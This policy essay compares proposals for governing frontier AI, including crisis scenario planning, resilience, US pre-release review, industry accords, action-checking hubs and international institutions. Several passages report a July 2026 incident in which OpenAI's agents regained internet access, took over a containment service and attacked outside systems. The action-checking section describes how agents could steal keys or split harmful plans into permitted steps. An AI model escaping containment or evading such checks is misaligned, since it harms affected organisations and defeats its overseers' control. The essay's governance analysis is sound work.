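Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI in August 2026, in a programme run by the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Much of their motivation came from Britain's experience with COVID-19. An influenza pandemic had topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease. They also object that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

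Their pilot covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. They did this to avoid the bias in an American list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The finished library had 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

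They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. A rater answered five questions about each capability in each scenario.

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be, on a scale of three?
- How much harm would it do to others, on a scale of three?

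The answers form a matrix that a government can use to set priorities. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm, while another might want only those that could stop a crisis outright. Both can use the same matrix, so a government doesn't have to repeat the ratings when a new minister has a different attitude to risk.

The team did the ratings itself and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It rightly treats the results as tentative.

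- Twelve of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before a crisis.
- The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyberattacks.
- Bringing government institutions into action and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules for setting priorities.
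- Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

If the agreement between rules were reliable, a government could start preparing before it had settled its attitude to risk. But part of the agreement comes from how the team defined the rules. They counted a capability as "no-regret" in a scenario if it was at least partly effective and did no severe harm. Their "do-no-harm" rule is a stricter version of the same test, so the two are likely to produce similar rankings. When they counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, the ranking no longer held. Institutional mobilisation qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed AI in 32 percent.

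If all 12 capabilities are needed at once, that is more worrying. If each works 90 percent of the time and they fail independently, all 12 work together only 28 percent of the time. Raising each to 99 percent brings that to 89 percent. A government that spreads its budget thinly over all 12 could therefore end up with a response that usually fails. However, real capabilities can probably substitute for one another more than yes-or-no ratings imply.

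A scenario list also omits whatever its writers did not imagine. Choosing scenarios by combination helps because it makes the team consider cases they would otherwise skip, but it cannot reveal a question that nobody asked. If a fourth yes-or-no question matters, there are 16 combinations, and eight scenarios can cover at most half of them. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a different team would have drawn a different set.

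Omitting a crisis from the library does less damage when that crisis calls for actions that other crises also need. A government that could quickly find and shut down a runaway system in a data centre would have been better prepared for July 2026, even if its library contained nothing like OpenAI's message board. This protection is limited, since Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic and still lacked measures suited to the pandemic that came.

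With this kind of preparation, attribution is less necessary in the first hours, because officials have to contain the system whoever is running it. Jurisdiction becomes more important, since the state where the computers are located can cut them off most easily. The matrix also contains no triggers, so a minister can use it to see that the country needs a way to contain rogue AI, but not to decide when to start funding it.

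### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing the enemy's first strike and still being able to retaliate. Submarines and hardened missile silos made this possible for both superpowers, so neither had to launch on an ambiguous warning. Frelinger and Mueller modeled their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 on this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most valuable work.

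One strategy would have the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to keep the country's later options open, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

The earlier example of a leader and a laggard shows how resilience could reduce the temptation to attack. With abrupt progress and a 50 percent chance that an attack would succeed, the laggard attacked once it saw more than a 30 percent chance of the leader gaining a military advantage. If the leader's industry is resilient enough to cut the attack's chance of success to 20 percent, that threshold rises to 75 percent. The laggard would then wait at every estimate in the range used earlier, 5 to 60 percent.

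Rideout also reduces the need for verification. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough doesn't need to know exactly how close the rival is, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it has to know early enough to sabotage the project. Rideout still relies on deterrence, which comes mostly from denying an attacker success.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker here because planners know less about the attack the country would have to survive. American planners could estimate how many warheads the Soviet Union had and how thick a silo had to be. Nobody can say whether a rival would first use advanced AI against satellites, submarines or banks. An AI good enough to find submarines would also undermine the forces that let a country ride out a nuclear attack. Rideout therefore works best against gradual or uneven progress, where the country has some time to see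 which defences it needs.

The leader's resilience does not reassure a laggard about what happens if it waits. China would still fear American superintelligence however well America protected its data centres. It would attack less because attacks would fail, but fear might lead it to make other preparations.

### Resilience as a source of advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience on grounds that a government racing to develop AI might accept. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. Companies are now putting unpredictable AI agents into many such systems.

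If so, a country's gain from AI depends on the benefits minus the damage from accidents. Jackson describes four futures between abundance and catastrophe: a large net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net cost and a large net cost. He imagines that the country that loses the race to advanced AI gets the technology later but suffers 5 percent less damage from it. The figures below add invented amounts and a three-year head start for the winner.

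| Future | Yearly benefit | Leader's yearly damage | Leader's net gain | Runner-up's net gain | When the runner-up's total passes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 543 years |
| Small net benefit | 100 | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 10 years |
| Small net cost | 100 | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| Large net cost | 100 | 200 | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the start, though both lose |

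Slightly better resilience can therefore beat a head start, but only if the damage is close to or greater than the benefits. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when damage is small. Resilience works as insurance for a government that cannot tell which of the four futures it will get, and he notes that neither the American nor the Chinese national strategy treats it as a source of advantage.

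Most of the measures he suggests are ordinary. People can keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot reach. Companies can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces dozens of unwanted parts instead of thousands. Power and water companies can keep manual controls working. Data centres can learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else. Many data centres would find this difficult today.

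These measures make deterrence less necessary because they limit the damage from accidents and from attackers who were not deterred. They don't remove the need for attribution. Jackson wants infrastructure operators to be able to quickly identify what caused an incident, so that they can prevent another and regain public confidence.

A company may have little reason to pay for protection if its suppliers don't. Suppose a hospital has a 5 percent chance each year of causing its own AI incident, and each of its 20 suppliers has a 2 percent chance of passing one on. The hospital's total risk is about 37 percent. If it spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the total falls only to 34 percent. Jackson reports that scholars saw the same problem in protecting infrastructure after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that they wanted businesses to solve it together. Liability could also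 help, so accountability remains important alongside resilience.

Cost is a fair objection even to measures that planners call "no-regret". Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any precaution looks worthwhile compared with a possible catastrophe, and that money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Manual controls need trained staff every year, including years when nothing goes wrong.

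Abrupt change is a more serious problem, because most of Jackson's measures slow the spread of damage so that people have time to respond. These measures would help much less if an AI attacked thousands of networks in one afternoon and then adapted to the repairs. Building resilience also takes time, and Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin immediately with whatever they can finish quickly.

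### Biological threats and the case for societal resilience

RAND has also tested crisis decision-making on biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten runs of a scenario with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND designs each scenario in the series as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to more powerful AI.

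The participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether the government would do better to restrict AI models or to pursue the people likely to misuse them. It also depended on which acts they thought should bring an escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security. Experts disagree on such questions, so a plan that needs them answered first may never start.

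Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top need. A laboratory that finds an unfamiliar virus in a city's sewage gives doctors a head start, whether a terrorist, a state or a careless researcher released it. This reduces the need for attribution and deterrence at the start of an outbreak, though neither helps produce a vaccine. The exercises show what experts wanted, but they did not test whether surveillance would detect an engineered virus soon enough.

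Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence today, should become central to managing AI's risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, making each model safe and restricting access will not be enough, because some attackers will have capable models anyway.

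Strengthening domestic defenses makes jurisdiction over developers less important. A state with no authority over a laboratory in California or Beijing can still repair its own hospitals' software, and it can do so before criminals obtain an open-weight model. However, it cannot do much through such defenses about a foreign company's unsafe tests of AI agents until those agents reach its own systems.

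Their wider argument does contain a forecast. They think the pace at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. As evidence about capabilities, they point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

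This evidence is less reassuring for security than it seems. Success in breaking into a computer is easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks of this kind. Slow organisations may also delay defence more than attack, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them, and a sensible first step would be to change any rules that delay software repairs in organisations such as hospitals.

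## Institutions proposed for governing private developers

Resilience does not stop a company from running a careless test, so some institution still has to supervise the companies that build frontier models. The many proposed designs differ most in who learns that a model has gained a dangerous capability, who decides how to respond, and who can compel the company to obey.

| Design | Who learns | Who decides | Who can compel |
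|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government access before release | The company, then security agencies | On paper the company, in practice often the government | Nobody under the order itself |
| Private certification | The company and a private body it has joined | The private body | The body, by withholding the certificate |
| White House Accord | The company, its auditor and its board | The company | Nobody directly |
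| Checks on actions | Nobody needs to | Fixed rules, applied to each action | Whoever controls the system the agent wants to use |
| International agency | Inspectors | A board of member states | Member states |
| Cartel of leading states | The members' governments | Those governments jointly | Each government, over its own companies |

### Government access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a voluntary review of such models.

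1. Federal agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
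4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, says an earlier version would have allowed 90 days. Public release usually comes after the partners have had access, so ordinary customers may wait much longer than 30 days.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As Just Security pointed out, Trump could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the time was too short.

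The design assumes that a model's abilities are mostly settled by the time its developer plans a release, and that a month of testing will find the dangerous ones. Suppose 20 government testers work on a model eight hours a day for 22 days, a total of 3,520 hours. If 100,000 customers each spend ten minutes trying to get around its safeguards on release day, their total is almost 17,000 hours. The testers are more skilled and can use AI agents to help, but it would not be surprising if the customers found something they had missed.

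A review tied to release also does not cover what happens inside the laboratory. On 8 July 2026, the day Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, the agents that later attacked Hugging Face regained internet access. They ran mainly on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release date would have started the 30-day period.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes laws that cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator supervising the whole company could ask about prototypes and the security of tests. But the law has to define a large developer, usually by spending or computation, so it would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

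### Whether the review is a licence

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration approved. Conner thinks no developer that saw what happened to Anthropic could treat such a request as optional.

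The Center for American Progress is on the left, but some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that an involuntary approval system would follow, and considers it confirmed by 26 June.

The argument rests on two cases, and the threat to OpenAI is inferred from their timing. OpenAI said only that limiting the launch was the best way to work with the administration. It added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported. Still, the request had most of the effect of a licence, because it changed what a company did with its main product.

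Developers lack a protection that a licence would normally give them, since a licence holder can go to court if an official revokes the licence without good reason. Anthropic had no such protection when the government forced Fable 5 off the market after reportedly approving its release. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials act after the fact and without clear rules.

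Secrecy makes this worse. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As an example of what could go wrong, Conner says a president could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and refuse the Democrats.

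Defenders of the review can answer that the test questions have to be secret, and that describing a flaw publicly would help attackers. Speed matters too, and Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. These are good reasons for hiding the questions, but not for hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, or how a company can appeal.

Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, complained that the order created a useful framework but failed to make it mandatory. The two positions are fairly compatible, since a statute could make the review compulsory for developers and also bind the officials who run it. There is a separate dispute over who should run it. Lori Trahan,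 a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants civilian leadership, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department already has a civilian testing centre, which agreed in May to examine unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

### Private certification

Some people doubt that any government agency could keep up with advances in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer could choose to join one. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect the developer from civil suits over harm customers caused by misusing its models.

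Ball argued that the law should set up a process for solving problems and leave the solutions open, because nobody can predict what governing AI will require. Algorithms were improving by roughly 400 percent a year, he wrote, so an expensive new capability might cost a tenth as much within about twelve months. Rules written for earlier models had already failed to account for models trained to reason. Several private bodies could try different methods at once, and a method that failed would not bind the whole industry. A private body could also pass safety information between companies that might break competition law by sharing it directly.

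Under the bargain, if a criminal used a certified model to destroy a hospital's records, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer, and the criminal would probably have no money. Certification would not have protected OpenAI in the July attack, because no customer misused anything. Developers would therefore still have a financial reason to contain their own tests, but less reason to make models hard to misuse, unless the private body required it.

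A developer that can choose its overseer may choose the most lenient one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against overseers lowering their standards to attract developers. For instance, the government could cancel the authorisation of a body that certified careless companies. Officials would still have to recognise carelessness, so the plan reduces but does not eliminate the government's need for expertise.

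### The White House Accord

The current private arrangement in the United States is looser than Ball's. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

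- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers training as well as release, so its terms, unlike the executive order's, include the kind of test that went wrong in July. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for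 safety.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No deadline has been set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

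On this schedule, companies will hire auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The companies also set those standards themselves, so an auditor will have to report that a company complied even if the standard it met is weak.

The accord assumes that companies will detect dangerous behaviour and that their managers will act on it. The first assumption is reasonable, since OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board well before the attack. The second is doubtful. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A strong board committee might have overruled the executives, but only if it had received the warnings.

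The promises may be easier to enforce than they look. American consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that law nationally, and its head, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. If a company falsely announces that an independent auditor has checked its models, the commission could sue. California is already making a similar argument against OpenAI. But a company could protect itself from such suits by promising very little.

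### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor has a conflict of interest if it could lose a client by doing honest work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001, had earned about $25 million in one year for auditing the company and slightly more for providing it with other services. Capture is a broader problem, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, share their outlook, or hope to work for them.

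An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the payment of auditors matters. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had a second team check their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

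The six companies could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. It would probably work less well for AI, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. In Gujarat, a second team could check the first by measuring emissions from the same chimney again.

The usual reply to worries about regulatory capture is that the companies' engineers know the models best and outsiders may not know what to ask. OpenAI has used this expertise to propose laws as well as to comply with them. Its plan for federal regulation would write the substance of state laws such as California's into federal law, then stop states from making their own, and would strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI would probably not have asked for a stronger testing centre if it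 only wanted to escape scrutiny, although it would also benefit from facing one regulator instead of fifty.

The reply is partly right, but it treats expertise and access as the same thing. The three outsiders who investigated the July attack had plenty of skill, and they learned a great deal within days once OpenAI gave them access.

Medical device regulation offers a more encouraging precedent. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers know their devices best, but they have to give reviewers evidence before selling a device, and the FDA can order a recall. Rost thinks this works partly because most devices do one narrow job that reviewers can still assess. The FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI,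 the kind of AI that frontier developers build. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

### Checking actions instead of systems

All these designs need somebody to understand the model. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design that does not. A pharmacist dispensing a controlled drug needs evidence that the prescription is valid, but does not examine the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, an AI agent could plan freely but could not carry out certain high-risk actions by itself. It would first have to collect proof from independent sources that the conditions for the action were met.

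Suppose an agent has written a new feature for a company's software and wants to put it into service.

1. The agent declares what it wants to do to a central program called the hub. The hub issues a random identifier for this one request and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent goes to three separate services. One confirms that the code passed its tests and that the tests covered 94.2 percent of it. Another reports on the human reviewers' approvals, and the last reports on a security scan.
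3. Each service signs its answer with a secret cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. The signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter the answer, save it for later or use it for another request.
4. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and refuses if anything is missing.
5. It then applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, two people must have approved it, no reviewer's comment may be unresolved, and the scan must have found no serious flaws.
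6. If the request passes, the hub installs the software or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The hub would make the same decision for a weak model as for a strong one, so the rule does not require forecasting capabilities or detecting changes in them. It does rely on the agent being unable to steal a signing key, take over one of the services or find another way in, an assumption that becomes less safe as models get better at hacking.

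In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a service meant to help contain them. Agents that can do that could probably get around the hub too. The hub also does nothing about a criminal who runs agents on his own computer, because nobody can make him install a hub, though his target could still demand proof before accepting an instruction from outside.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous. A service may sign a statement that is false or soon becomes false. An agent can also break a harmful plan into permitted steps, each of which could be supported by genuine evidence. For example, it might copy a hospital's records to a new server, shut down the old one because it is no longer needed, and then delete the new copy as a duplicate.

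He replies that institutions already face this last problem, since a doctor can write a formally valid prescription for a bad purpose. Human review of unusual patterns would catch some cases, and ordinary containment would still be necessary. The comparison is reasonable when requests are few, but an agent can request thousands of actions an hour, so reviewers would need to work much faster than a medical board. The method looks most useful for honest companies whose agents make mistakes, and such mistakes may well cause most accidents.

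### An international agency

A national agency cannot inspect laboratories in other countries. In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. This body could inspect the projects, require audits and restrict the use of their systems.

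The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of member states, which can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council. An AI agency built the same way could not compel the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto the Council's decisions. The agency would also depend on dangerous projects staying large enough to find and capabilities changing slowly enough for a board of diplomats to respond.

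*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lighter version, in which the agency would certify governments instead of companies by checking that each country's own regulator enforced minimum standards. Members would then ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries and exports of chips to them. Aviation works somewhat like this, since the United States can bar a country's airlines from starting new services if that country's safety authority falls short of international standards. The threat of losing trade would compel countries to comply, and no country could veto the restrictions. However, the proposal leaves out military AI, and governments may be tempted to classify their most worrying projects as military.

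The present American government would not join either version. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke of rejecting global governance of AI. Without the United States, a certification scheme would require its members to give up most of the best models. Supporters can answer that governments change and that agencies take years to design. The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency. Four years may be too long to wait in the case of AI, but creating an agency will take even longer if nobody has designed it beforehand.

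### A cartel of leading states

The RAND and Perry World House essays on the race for advanced AI also raise the idea of an "AI cartel" made up of the few states that host frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China. These states could agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else, and perhaps to slow their own AI development.

Nuclear export controls are a partial precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and a few other suppliers agreed to limit nuclear exports, although they were rivals in most other areas, because none of them wanted more nuclear powers. Washington and Beijing similarly share an interest in keeping tools for making biological weapons away from terrorists, and two governments can reach a bargain more easily than 190.

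Cartels tend to fail because members cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two members each gain 10 a year while both show restraint. If one cheats, it gains 30 a year until the other finds out, after which both race and gain 4 a year each. Over ten years, restraint brings each member 100, while cheating brings 66 if discovered after one year and 118 if discovered after three. Cheating becomes the better choice if it stays hidden for more than about two years and four months. If progress is abrupt, the cheat may keep its advantage even after discovery, and then no later punishment makes restraint the better choice. A cartel therefore needs gradual progress or quick detection.

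Open-weight models are a more immediate difficulty. Chinese companies publish some of the most capable ones, which a cartel could not control. The Chinese government would have to stop its own companies from publishing their best work, and they would lose some influence abroad as a result. Countries outside the cartel would also object that two governments had reserved a valuable technology for themselves. The cartel could reduce this resentment by restricting only a few narrow abilities, such as help with engineering viruses, and leaving the rest on sale. But this would work only if developers could remove an ability and keep users from restoring it.

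### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from forming a cartel. They held two summits in the autumn of 2026, and no signed text on AI is known to have come from either.

| When | Subject | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" for AI | A remark by Trump, without details |
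| November 2026 | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | A remark by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reported the September announcement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported the two sides' different descriptions of the November meeting. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's version. Of the four claims, his is the most specific and has the least written support. An unwritten understanding can still affect what officials do, but neither side can show that the other has broken it.

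The incident channel is the most promising item because neither government has to limit its AI, let in inspectors or agree on a forecast. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The United States could use a similar channel for AI to tell China that agents attacking a Chinese network had escaped from an American company and that the US government had not sent them.

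Experience suggests that China may not answer a call. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may also suspect that a warning is a lie to cover a real attack. But an unanswered call does almost no harm, and the two sides could agree beforehand on evidence to send with a warning, such as technical traces that the other side could check on its own machines.

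A channel between governments also cannot work faster than companies report incidents to their own governments. If the victim in July had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could at first have used the channel only to say that they knew nothing about it, because OpenAI had not yet recognised that the agents were its own. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants compulsory incident reporting and investigative powers because voluntary reports have proved insufficient. Europe already requires reporting, but Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. An American law would help the channel only if it covered unreleased models and required a first report within hours, before the company knew exactly what its agents had done.
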